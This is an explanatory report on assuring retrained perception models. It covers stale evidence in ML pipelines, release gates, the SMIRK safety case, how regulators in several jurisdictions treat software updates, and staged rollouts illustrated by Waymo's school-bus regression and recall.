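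Steps that evaluate a model were the most exposed to stale results, and their output is the evidence for a release. In January 2024, someone corrected a line in the script that the property tax assessor's office in Cook County, Illinois, uses to measure how fair its home valuations are. The line had limited estimated values to at most 1 instead of at least 1. The project had not listed the script as a dependency, so DVC would have kept the old fairness results. The maintainers added the scripts to the list that August, and the replay found no further cases in the next 141 changes. A perception team could make the same mistake by changing how much two boxes must overlap to count as a match, then reusing detection rates from before the change.

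A program can find most of the missing dependencies by following the files that each script imports. In the replay, this cut the share of changes with outdated results from 3.3% to 0.4%, while the share of steps that had to run rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%. Rerunning a random tenth of the reused results is a weaker safeguard. If a missing dependency alters one result in each of ten releases, the reruns have about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of never catching it. Most projects in the replay were small and little known, so a carmaker's rates could be quite different.

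### Separating training from approval

A developer who has spent two months on a detector wants it to pass and may accept weak evidence without meaning to deceive anyone. The people who train the detector should therefore not hold the sealed test data, set the limits or approve the release.

Software can enforce part of this record-keeping. Mukhopadhyaya and Nallab built a release gate that checks who signed each test result and which versions it describes. They tried it on nine faults, including a team that signed off its own robustness test and a failed result that someone had changed to a pass. The gate blocked eight. A simpler gate that accepted any valid signature blocked three, and a gate that relied on the test scheduler blocked only one. All three gates let through a result with an unlisted dependency. That failure is more informative than the eight successes, because Mukhopadhyaya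 and Nallab designed their gate with such faults in mind.

The limits need a date that the developers cannot alter. If the team writes its gate in a shared document, it can loosen a limit after seeing the results, and the final document will not show the change. The custodian of the test data can prevent this by storing a signed copy of the gate before releasing any results.

If a team keeps its rejected candidates, an auditor can count how many it tried. The count matters because, as the release tests showed, a team that tries 100 harmful candidates will almost certainly find one that passes by luck. The weights of a small detector take up only megabytes, so storage space is rarely a good reason to delete them.

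### SMIRK, an open safety case

SMIRK is an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians and runs only in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, data and safety assurance case, which they believe was the first complete and open one for a learned component in a driver-assistance system. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that calls for 34 linked documents and other items of evidence.

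A matrix in the safety case connects each requirement to the data. For example, the detector has to place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position, so labelled boxes may be at most 10% larger than necessary. Semcon led the development of the model, and engineers from another company, Infotiv, tested it on data not used in training. The separation was incomplete because the three people who decided that two of the system tests had passed came from Semcon and from RISE, a research institute that had supported the development.

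SMIRK also has an out-of-distribution monitor, a network that compresses and reconstructs the part of the image where the detector reports a pedestrian. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike the training data, so SMIRK does not brake, though the driver still can. This is meant to prevent sudden stops for objects such as traffic cones. In the parking system, an alarm stops the car instead.

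On 158,066 test images within 80 metres, the monitor cut false detections from 330 to 23, which brought the detector within the permitted rate. But it also raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. In the results for separate groups, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were images of the only man in the test data, a construction worker. None of the three pedestrian figures in the training data was a construction worker, so the monitor probably rejected him as unfamiliar. The overall miss rate was still within its limit. Borg and colleagues do not include the construction worker among the main faults they list, which concern children, partly hidden pedestrians and objects closer than 10 metres, where they switched the monitor off.

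An auditor who had only the detector's results would not know about these misses. The team would also have to measure them again after retraining either network. But SMIRK's safety case covers a single release, and Borg and colleagues left updating it to later research. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an earlier paper on the project, described plans for a later version with continuous data collection and nightly uploads.

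### Keeping the assurance case current

An assurance case stays current only if each claim is linked to its evidence, to the versions and assumptions behind that evidence, and to triggers that mark the claim as stale. In the invented record, the claims about finding pedestrians and about the monitor become stale when detector 5.2b replaces 5.1, but the claim about the brakes does not. If the links are complete, a program can identify the stale claims from the version numbers. Findings from operation can also be triggers, so the three missed cats should reopen the claim about animals.

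Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, built a tool that regenerates part of an assurance case automatically. Their example is a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. They modelled the robot in PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden area. When an engineer saves the file that lists the properties to check, the tool:

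1. runs PRISM on the model;
2. reads the results;
3. writes a new argument with one claim for each property, linked to its result.

This avoids mistakes in copying results by hand, but a person still has to judge the results. Of the 17 properties in the example, 11 produce a number but set no limit on it, so the tool cannot determine whether a lower probability of success is acceptable. The tool also monitors only the properties file. If an engineer changed only the robot's model, the tool would apparently keep the old argument.

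The researchers have only proposed the parts that would run after release. Run-time monitors would reopen a claim when an assumption failed or when confidence in the claim fell below a threshold, such as 0.95. After an update, software would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and the team would renew the evidence in order of cost and importance to safety. For now, engineers add the necessary tags by hand. The researchers also left learned components to future work. These would be harder to include because new evidence for a detector may require thousands of labelled pedestrians, whereas PRISM can recalculate its results on command.

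Other work covers separate parts of the problem. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes an existing method for finding the affected parts of an assurance case for a machine-learning component, but the method relies on engineers having already linked the system to the case. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose separate software for building, checking and archiving each version of a safety case. Zheng and colleagues call for research on when evidence from operation should strengthen a claim and when it should overturn the claim.

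### What teams record in practice

Few teams seem to keep records like these. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how teams monitor and audit machine-learning systems. Many propose designs or prototypes, and fewer test them over a long period in real use.

Foalem and colleagues examined 85 open-source projects that use software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. The developers mostly logged training scores and settings, and rarely logged results for separate groups of people. For a pedestrian detector, such logs would show average performance but not performance on each subset of the data. Zampetti and colleagues studied 53,925 open-source projects and found that tools for tracking experiments were much more common than tools for checking a model after release. A developer benefits from an experiment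 tracker the same day, but often has to rebuild part of the system to monitor a released model.

The review also found that documents go out of date as code and data change, and that it is often unclear who is responsible for a failure. One tool addresses the first problem by prompting developers to write documentation as they work and linking it to the code. Open-source projects have fewer obligations than a carmaker, so none of this shows what happens inside car companies. The choice of studies is also somewhat uncertain, because two reviewers judging which full papers to include had an initial agreement of only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They settled their differences by discussion.

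### Limits of the record

An auditor may not be able to train the same model again, even from a complete record. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, and small rounding differences grow during training, so the same code, data and seed may produce different weights. Mukhopadhyaya and Nallab tried to rerun steps from 40 of their cases, and only three gave complete and consistent results. Four gave different results when they ran the same version twice, and most of the others failed because of missing files, missing software or errors in the code. An auditor can instead check the hash of the archived weights and repeat the tests on them. Retraining a few times with different seeds would also show whether candidate 5.2b's results were typical or due to chance.

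Privacy duties can require a team to delete part of the evidence. If the team stores one hash for the whole dataset and then deletes 12 images, nobody can verify the rest. Storing a separate hash for each image solves that problem. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that teams retiring a system keep the minimum evidence needed for later checks and delete material that could expose private information. That advice is harder to follow if the dog's owner appears in the recording behind finding F-412 and asks the company to delete it. Blurring the owner might preserve the test, but the team would have to confirm that detector 5.1 still misses the dog in the blurred version.

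Suppliers may withhold weights or training data. A carmaker that buys its detector can still record the hash of each delivered file, run its own release gate and require notice of changes. But it cannot check whether its test recordings were in the supplier's training data, so an independent assessor may need access to both sets of data. Online models are harder to control. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may update one without the customer's involvement. A team that uses an online model to draft labels should save the labels, since the same request may produce different ones a month later.

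Fear of liability can also leave gaps in the records. SMIRK's industrial partners were so reluctant to be associated with it that the project removed most of the record of what each had contributed.

A record can also be complete and still contain poor reasoning. One of SMIRK's written requirements is that in 99% of five-frame sequences, the system misses a pedestrian in at most one frame. This allows failure in 1% of sequences, but the table of results uses a limit of 3%. With the monitor on, 2.3% of the final test sequences failed, which Borg and colleagues counted as a pass. One of the limits may be a typing error, but two formal inspections and a separate testing team did not remove the conflict. Outsiders can find it because the project published both numbers.

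The invented record has a similar weakness. Every entry is there, but none gives the reason the requirement covers only animals at least 30 cm tall, which excludes many cats. The auditor should ask where the number came from. If the team chose it because the simulator had no smaller animals, they fitted the requirement to their data, and detector 5.2b could pass the gate without being able to detect those cats.

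## What regulators require when a model changes

Some laws require a public authority to approve a new detector before the company puts it in cars, even if the detector has passed the release gate. Others let the company release the detector on its own judgement, and the authority steps in if the detector proves dangerous. US medical-device law also lets the regulator approve a plan for future changes when it approves the original product.

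Under all of these laws, the maker makes the first decision about a retraining, because an authority cannot review one it has not heard about. The laws differ in the question the maker must answer, the evidence it needs, and how soon anyone outside the company looks at that evidence.

### Vehicle approval and software updates

The EU, the UK and Japan use type approval under a 1958 United Nations agreement. An approval authority examines a sample vehicle, and the maker can then sell others of the same design. A later software update can make those vehicles differ from the design the authority approved.

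The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) sets the rules for such updates. The authority first audits the maker's system for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the maker then has to assess and record:

- whether the update adds or changes functions compared with the approved vehicle;
- whether the earlier test results still cover the changed vehicle;
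- whether the update affects any approved system, and whether the maker sought approval for it;
- confirmation that the update passed the maker's own verification and validation.

If the update affects something the authority approved, the maker must contact the authority, which can accept that the old approval still holds or ask for a new test report. If the maker finds no effect, it can release the update without asking the authority. India has a similar national rule, and ICAT's *Interpretation Manual AIS 190 SUMS* (2024), a guide from an Indian test centre, gives bug fixes as an example of updates that don't affect approvals.

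It is hard to say whether a learned detector's old test results still apply after retraining. Retraining can change any of the detector's outputs, so on a strict reading the old results never cover the new version. On a looser reading, they do if the detector has the same job and still passes the same tests. The regulation has no separate rule for neural networks, so two makers could retrain similar detectors and reach opposite conclusions. Auditors might not notice the difference, because they mainly examine whether the maker has a sound process for deciding. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, describes its assessment in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* as a review of the management system combined with interviews.

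The regulation also provides for an identification number, the RXSWIN, for the software relevant to a given approval. The maker has to change this number only if an update leads to a new or extended approval. Two detectors with different weights can therefore carry the same number if the maker decided that the retraining did not affect the approval. To tell them apart, an inspector has to consult the maker's register, which must list the software versions and the data for checking them, such as hashes.

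In the EU, these duties take effect in stages between July 2022 and July 2029. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, they have applied since 7 July 2026 to new complete vehicles whose makers use updates to change approved characteristics after registration.

Type approval is not well suited to cars already on the road, because its procedures are designed for vehicles in production. In April 2026, France proposed letting makers extend an approval to cover updates for registered cars even after production has ended, according to a list of UN documents kept by GlobalAutoRegs. The proposal would also allow separate approvals for the software in new and older cars. Without an arrangement like this, it is unclear how a maker would get approval for a retrained detector in a car model it no longer builds.

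### The UN regulation on automated driving

Regulation 156 covers updates to any vehicle software. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-rules forum, WP.29, adopted a separate regulation that will cover automated driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes WP.29 as a forum where several dozen governments, including those of the United States and China, coordinate their vehicle rules.

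The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that it should take effect in about a month, but the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the draft becomes UN Regulation 185 at the end of January 2027.

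Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system covering the whole life of the driving system. They will also have to show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, monitor and report its performance on the road, and store safety-relevant data for the authorities. According to UN News, the driving system has to drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

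A safety case suits learned components in one respect, since a fixed track test covers only a few of the scenes a detector will meet. But it makes the effect of a retraining harder to judge. The authority could run a retrained version through the same fixed test, whereas a safety case requires somebody to work out which parts of the argument the retraining has undermined, and the maker knows far more about that than the authority does.

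Delegates are already working on changes. The papers for their October 2026 meetings, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, include a British list of requirements that have no instructions for assessing them. Japan raised the concern that investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause in end-to-end systems, in which a single model does everything from perception to decisions. Final amendments are due by January 2029, according to the timetable on GlobalAutoRegs.

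The Netherlands proposed that authorities audit an "AI management system" that covers the maker's data, training, testing and change control. It said one advantage is that authorities would not have to re-approve each model update. The authority would judge the company's process and the company would judge the model, which would extend the approach of Regulation 156. However, a sound process can still let errors through, as happened with SMIRK's contradictory limits.

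A supplier such as DENSO may sell one driving system to several carmakers, each of which needs its own approval. British officials have considered approving the driving system as a separate unit, so that one assessment could cover several vehicle types. The drawbacks they list include suppliers withholding information and uncertainty about who is legally responsible.

The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* has governed the approval of driving systems in fully automated vehicles since 2022. A 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, adds technical specifications for automated valet parking, which would cover a production version of the parking system in the earlier sections.

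### Aviation

In European aviation, every change to an approved aircraft design needs approval. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as strength, reliability or airworthiness, and major otherwise. A company that holds a design organisation approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) can classify changes and approve minor ones itself. Major changes generally need EASA's own approval.

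For the most safety-critical software, EASA's guidance treats a change to the executable code as major unless it only moves a parameter within a range that the maker has already verified. A network's weights are parameters, so in principle retraining could fall under this exception, but in practice makers verify a network at one setting of its weights. The certified regions of weights described earlier would come closer to meeting the condition, but so far they cover only small networks and single layers.

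EASA's approach to learned components, called learning assurance, applies to the steps that produce the network, because individual weights cannot be traced to requirements as lines of code are in conventional software assurance. The applicant defines the operational design domain, shows that the data represent it, documents the training, and tests the trained network on independent data before and after installing it on the aircraft's computer.

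The second issue of EASA's guidance, from March 2024, covers only models that developers train before approval and then freeze, which excludes models that keep learning in service. Developers can still collect data in flight, retrain on the ground, and submit the new version as a design change. EASA proposed rules based on this work in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal sets out general requirements for trustworthy AI, and EASA planned a second proposal to apply them to particular areas of aviation.

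### The FDA's plans for future changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI-based medical devices before sale. When a maker changes a device, it must decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If so, the maker needs a new authorisation; otherwise, it records its reasons and proceeds. A maker that retrains its model every few months could have to apply repeatedly.

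In December 2022 Congress gave makers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, the maker can make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides the plan into three parts:

- *Description of modifications.* The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining on images from new scanners.
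- *Modification protocol.* The maker states how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, and what results the new version has to achieve.
- *Impact assessment.* The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that flags suspected bleeding in CT scans of the head. Under its plan, the company can retrain the software on scans from new machines and release the new version if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is at least 90% on 300 new scans with confirmed bleeds. A version that detects 285 of the bleeds has a sensitivity of 95% and a lower limit of about 92%, so it passes. A version that detects 279 has a sensitivity of 93%, but the company cannot release it under the plan because its lower limit is 89.5%. A real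 plan would also limit false alarms and set conditions for patient groups and scanner types.

Teaching the software to report skull fractures would fall outside the plan, because that changes what the device is for. A change would also fall outside the plan if the plan does not describe it, or if the company does not test it the way the plan specifies. In any of these cases, the company has to consider a new application. It generally needs a new authorisation to alter the plan itself. The FDA advises against long or vague lists of changes, because it has to be able to judge each change before it happens.

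An early imaging example is Caption Guidance, software that helps nurses and other users without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before Congress passed the law, and noted in its 2021 action plan on AI that the maker had used such a plan for future modifications. Plans of this kind are still uncommon. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025, of which apparently only dozens had an authorised plan.

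Like the release gate, the plan sets the pass mark before anyone sees the result. The FDA can check whether the mark is strict enough before the company has a particular model to defend. But the plan helps only with changes that someone foresaw, such as new scanners. Findings in a continuous engineering loop are often unexpected, so an existing plan may not cover the repair.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system is sold and a new one after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance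 and described them in the technical documentation.

The Act is less specific than the FDA's guidance about what such a description must contain. Unlike an FDA review, a new assessment under the Act may not involve anyone outside the company, because providers do the assessment themselves for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. A system on the market before its date comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly. Older systems therefore need no retrospective assessment, but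 providers have a reason to delay useful retraining.

The EU AI Act applies to cars and aircraft only indirectly. It exempts products covered by the EU's vehicle-approval and aviation laws from most of its provisions, but requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. EASA's 2025 proposal is partly a response to that requirement. A carmaker that retrains a pedestrian detector must therefore check the vehicle rules to find out whether the change needs approval.

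### Release first, recall later: the United States

US vehicle makers certify that their own cars meet federal standards for equipment such as brakes and lights, without waiting for the regulator, NHTSA, to agree. No federal standard sets a performance level for an automated driving system as a whole. A company can generally retrain its detector and send it to every car the same day, provided the cars still meet the existing standards.

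NHTSA regulates mainly after release. If a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, it must tell NHTSA within five working days, notify the owners and repair the vehicles free of charge. A software fix for such a defect counts as a recall even if the vehicles download it. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall, and since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving.

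A company does not have to report an update to NHTSA if it regards the update as an improvement rather than a defect repair. NHTSA therefore learns about many changes only because the old version failed. Whether an update is an improvement or a defect repair is a matter of judgement, and a company has reasons to call it an improvement, since a recall is public and may lead to an investigation.

States can add their own controls. California, for example, requires permits for driverless cars, and a company needs approval before it extends its service to new areas. The approval requirement applies when the operational design domain expands, but not necessarily when a company retrains a detector and keeps operating on the same streets.

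At the federal level, NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance. It opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 that will run for at least a year, according to its presentation to the UN working group, listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The revised guidance may include chapters on safety cases, monitoring and improvements after deployment.

### China's controls on over-the-air updates

Chinese rules leave much less to the maker. Under a 2022 notice from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, a carmaker has to file its over-the-air updates with the ministry before sending them out. What happens next depends on the content:

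- If the update does not affect safety, energy use, emissions or theft protection, the maker can go ahead after filing.
- If it does affect them, the maker also has to submit evidence that the cars still meet the requirements.
- If it changes details in the vehicle's market approval, the maker has to get the approval amended first.
- If it involves automated driving, meaning systems that do not need constant supervision by a driver, the ministry has to approve it.

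A further notice in February 2025, issued jointly with the market regulator, tightened supervision of updates and recalls and warned makers against using updates to hide defects. A mandatory national standard on software updates, GB 44496, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. China told the UN working group in January 2026 that its national rules on automated driving would be more detailed than the UN text.

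The filing requirement gives the ministry a record of changes that have not yet caused trouble, which NHTSA lacks. The ministry still may not be able to judge a retrained network from the documents. Unless it asks for results by slice, a maker can submit high average scores that hide regressions in a small group, as in the earlier wheelchair example.

### What the safety standards add

Engineers in all these countries also use voluntary standards, which describe good practice in more detail than most laws. Following a standard does not give a company permission to sell or update a product.

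Under ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, the maker sets up field monitoring before release. When monitoring reveals a new hazardous situation, the maker assesses the risk, decides whether to restrict or change the function, and repeats the parts of the safety analysis that the change affects. The standard leaves the definition of acceptable risk to the maker.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this to AI components. It covers collecting data from operation, retraining, and updating the safety argument after a change. According to CORDIS's *Foundations for Continuous Engineering of Trustworthy Autonomy*, the valet parking project contributed its use case to the document. Abbaspour and colleagues, whose method for deriving dataset requirements builds on ISO/PAS 8800, describe existing standards as high-level guidance. An engineer adding animal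 images to a dataset would find things to consider in ISO/PAS 8800, but not how many images to add.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is organised around the safety case. It calls for the developer to update the case after changes and to track safety performance indicators, which measure whether the case's assumptions still hold. For the parking car, one indicator might be how often the monitor reports an object that the detector missed. UL 4600 also calls for independent assessment, but it sets no minimum score for a detector.

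Research from the European Commission, listed among the October 2026 UN papers, tested simple indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. Indicators like these could reveal a bad update before anybody is hurt. But the recordings came from human drivers, and if a detector misses a pedestrian, the distances it reports may still look safe because they cover only the objects it detected.

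A standard can gain legal weight if an authority uses it to judge compliance. For example, the UN's guidance on Regulation 156 refers to ISO 24089, a standard for software updates. A manufacturer can still use another method if it persuades the authority that the method meets the regulation.

### Adding animals to the parking detector

In the invented record, the parking team retrained its detector after the detector missed a dog. Each jurisdiction's law would have treated that retraining differently.

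| Rules | Who decides that the change matters | What the maker has to show | When cars can receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UN vehicle approval | The maker, then the authority | The approval still covers the car, or new evidence | After the authority agrees, unless the maker finds no effect |
| European aviation | The approved design organisation, using EASA's criteria | The changed design meets the certification requirements | After approval |
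| FDA-style plan | The regulator, in advance | The new version passes the agreed tests | As soon as it passes |
| US vehicle law | The maker | No evidence in advance about the detector | Immediately |
| China | The maker classifies it, and the ministry reviews it | Evidence of continued compliance | After approval, for automated driving |

In the EU, the team would work through the questions in Regulation 156. The car can now respond to animals, which it could not do when the authority approved it, and its pedestrian test results come from the old detector. For both reasons, the team should go to the authority, with the results of its release gate as evidence. Retraining may have changed how well the detector finds pedestrians. A team that wanted to avoid the delay would therefore have a weak argument if it said that the car still stops for obstacles, as it always did, and that the approval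 mentions no list of animals.

An aircraft maker would find this argument harder to make. Under EASA's guidance, retraining a runway detector to find animals on the runway as well would be a major change if a failure could be catastrophic.

The FDA's approach does not apply to cars, but a vehicle authority could copy it. If a plan approved with the original detector had allowed new object classes, the team could have released the retrained detector, 5.2b, as soon as it passed the release gate. But the plan would have had to include that allowance before the dog appeared, and nobody on the team had considered animals. A plan broad enough to cover every unexpected case would leave the regulator with little to review.

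Under US federal law, the team could release the detector without prior approval. If the company decided that the failure to detect dogs was a safety defect, it would have to file a recall report within five working days, even if every car already had the corrected detector. In China, the ministry would have to approve the update first because the parking function drives without a supervising driver.

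### Fast fixes against review before release

The argument for fast release is that a known fault keeps endangering people while regulators review the fix. Waymo's cars, for example, drove into freeway construction zones again a month after the first incidents. The danger grows with the size of the fleet. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week, its old detector causes one serious failure every five million miles, and a new detector would prevent these failures. During a 13-week review, about as long as the FDA's 90-day target for a common type of device application, the old detector would cause about five serious failures.

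The argument for review is that updates can introduce faults as well as fix them. In October 2021 Tesla released a new version of its driver-assistance software, and some cars began to give false collision warnings and brake without cause. The recall covered 11,704 vehicles. Tesla withdrew the update and sent out a corrected version within about two days, and it knew of no crashes or injuries. The episode supports both review and fast updates, since a faulty update reached thousands of customers and a fast one repaired it. Drivers could easily notice and report this fault, but hardly anyone would notice if a detector became slightly worse at finding wheelchair users.

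The worst outcome of an insufficiently reviewed change involved conventional aircraft software, and it is the strongest reason to worry about rules that let the maker decide which changes matter. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing let an automatic system called MCAS move the tail surface that controls pitch by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. A 2020 review by the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that important certification engineers at the US aviation regulator did not know about the increase. MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The law required approval before the aircraft could fly, but approval gave little protection against a change that the reviewers had not examined.

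A rough calculation can show when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose that one update in ten introduces a fault that causes a serious failure every 500,000 miles, and that the company withdraws the faulty update after a week. In that week the fleet drives two million miles and has four such failures, so immediate release causes an average of 0.4 failures per update. Waiting 13 weeks results in about five failures, even if the review catches every bad update. With these numbers, immediate release is much safer.

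The result changes if the company can keep its cars out of the dangerous situation while it waits. If a restriction prevents 95% of the old detector's failures, the 13-week wait leads to about 0.26 failures, slightly fewer than immediate release. The result also changes if the new fault is hard to notice. A fault that stays in the fleet for ten weeks causes ten times as many failures, or about four per update on average.

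A reasonable rule would therefore let companies restrict their cars immediately, without permission, but require review of the retrained model before they lift the restriction. The parking operator could confine its cars to enclosed garages on the day of the finding and wait for approval of the new detector with little risk. Review before release is hardest to justify when use can't be restricted, as with a medical device that patients depend on every day.

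## Releasing a change and confirming that it worked

A new version can pass its release gate and any legal review and still contain faults too rare for the tests to reveal. A company therefore usually installs it on a few cars first. Once every car has it, the company needs to find out whether the failure that prompted the change has stopped. In November 2025, Waymo updated its cars to stop them driving past school buses that were loading children. A year later, the US regulator was still asking whether the update had worked.

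### Releasing in stages

A staged release usually goes in this order:

1. *Shadow running.* The new version runs beside the old one without controlling the car, as described earlier.
2. *A small share of the fleet.* The company installs the new version on perhaps 1% of its cars. It picks them at random within each city, so that they meet the same traffic as the cars that keep the old version.
3. *Stop and rollback limits.* The team compares the two groups, using limits it wrote down beforehand. Some events stop the release from reaching more cars, and more serious ones return the first cars to the old version.
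4. *Wider release.* If nothing crosses a limit, the company extends the new version to perhaps 10% of its cars and then to all of them.
5. *A check on the original failure.* The team counts how often the failure still happens and how often it could have happened.

The farther the cars in a stage drive, the more likely a fault is to appear. NHTSA estimated that in October 2025 Waymo had about 2,000 cars, each driving about 1,000 miles a week. The table gives the chance that a fault appears at least once in a week at each stage.

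| Cars with the new version | Miles in a week | Fault once in 10,000 miles | Fault once in 500,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20,000 | 86% | 4% |
| 200 | 200,000 | almost 100% | 33% |
| 2,000 | 2,000,000 | almost 100% | 98% |

The first stage catches common faults before they reach the whole fleet. It will probably miss the rarer fault, which would then spread fleet-wide and cause about four failures in the first full week.

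For frequent events, the team can set a limit from the old version's record. Suppose the old version brakes hard without reason once in 1,000 miles, and 20 cars each drive 1,000 miles a week. They should brake this way about 20 times a week. If the team stops the release at 30, an equally good version has a 2% chance of being stopped by bad luck, and a version that makes the error twice as often has about a 95% chance of being stopped. For a rare and serious event, such as driving past a pedestrian on a crossing, one case should be enough to stop the release until somebody finds the cause.

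The cars also have to encounter the conditions in which the new version might fail. Cars driven for a month in the summer holidays will meet few school buses, however many miles they cover, so that month is a poor test of how the new version handles them.

### How a software release led cars past school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has extended its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus. Other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses between 2014 and 2023, according to NHTSA figures in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

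Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from obstructing "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 the company released a change to how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, and the change reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the new predictions sometimes indicated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

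The priority-vehicle features predated the release and had not caused this behaviour before. The failure came from how these features used the prediction software's output, so an engineer who retested only the prediction software might have found it improved. The regression was in the whole system, and a better bus detector would not have prevented it.

The first event that Waymo later traced to the release happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued. Waymo found it through its own field monitoring. The same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, and then drove around its front, near children who were getting off. A news report about the Atlanta car led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October.

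The Atlanta case also prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to search the video from its buses. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo car, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But all 519 buses had cameras, installed in 2024 to catch drivers who pass illegally. The district counted 19 violations by 20 November, an average of 1.5 a week since the start of the school year, according to its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025).

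The first stage of a staged release would probably not have revealed this fault. If the new version caused at most 1.5 violations a week when running on the full Austin fleet, it would cause an average of at most 0.075 a week on 5% of the cars. The chance of seeing even one in four weeks would then be at most about 26%. Planned tests with real buses, or simulated tests with stopped school buses, could have produced hundreds of encounters in the same time.

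### The hotfix and the recall

In October Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses, found the cause and wrote a correction. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release it as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, and the last car received it eight weeks after the first known event.

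The same software contained other improvements for stopped school buses. Including them was reasonable for safety, but if violations fell afterwards, nobody outside Waymo could tell which change was responsible.

Austin's school district demanded in its letter that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked in an email whether Waymo had stopped or planned to, and whether it would file a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined to suspend service. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

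The district was asking for a restriction of just over eight hours a day, which is a large part of a taxi service's business, but it would have protected children while both sides waited for evidence about the hotfix. Waymo did restrict its service the following April, within hours of one of its cars driving into floodwater.

Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, and the company filed it on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of no collisions related to the fault, but it knew of 12 citations, dated from 25 September to 14 November.

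### Passings with other causes

The violations continued after the last update. In Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, the Austin school district cites a violation on 1 December as proof that the November changes had not solved the problem. FOX 7 Austin lists four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24. 13 December was a Saturday, so that date may be wrong, or the bus may have been on a weekend trip.

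The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, gives a preliminary account of the January case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction on a road with no central divider. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

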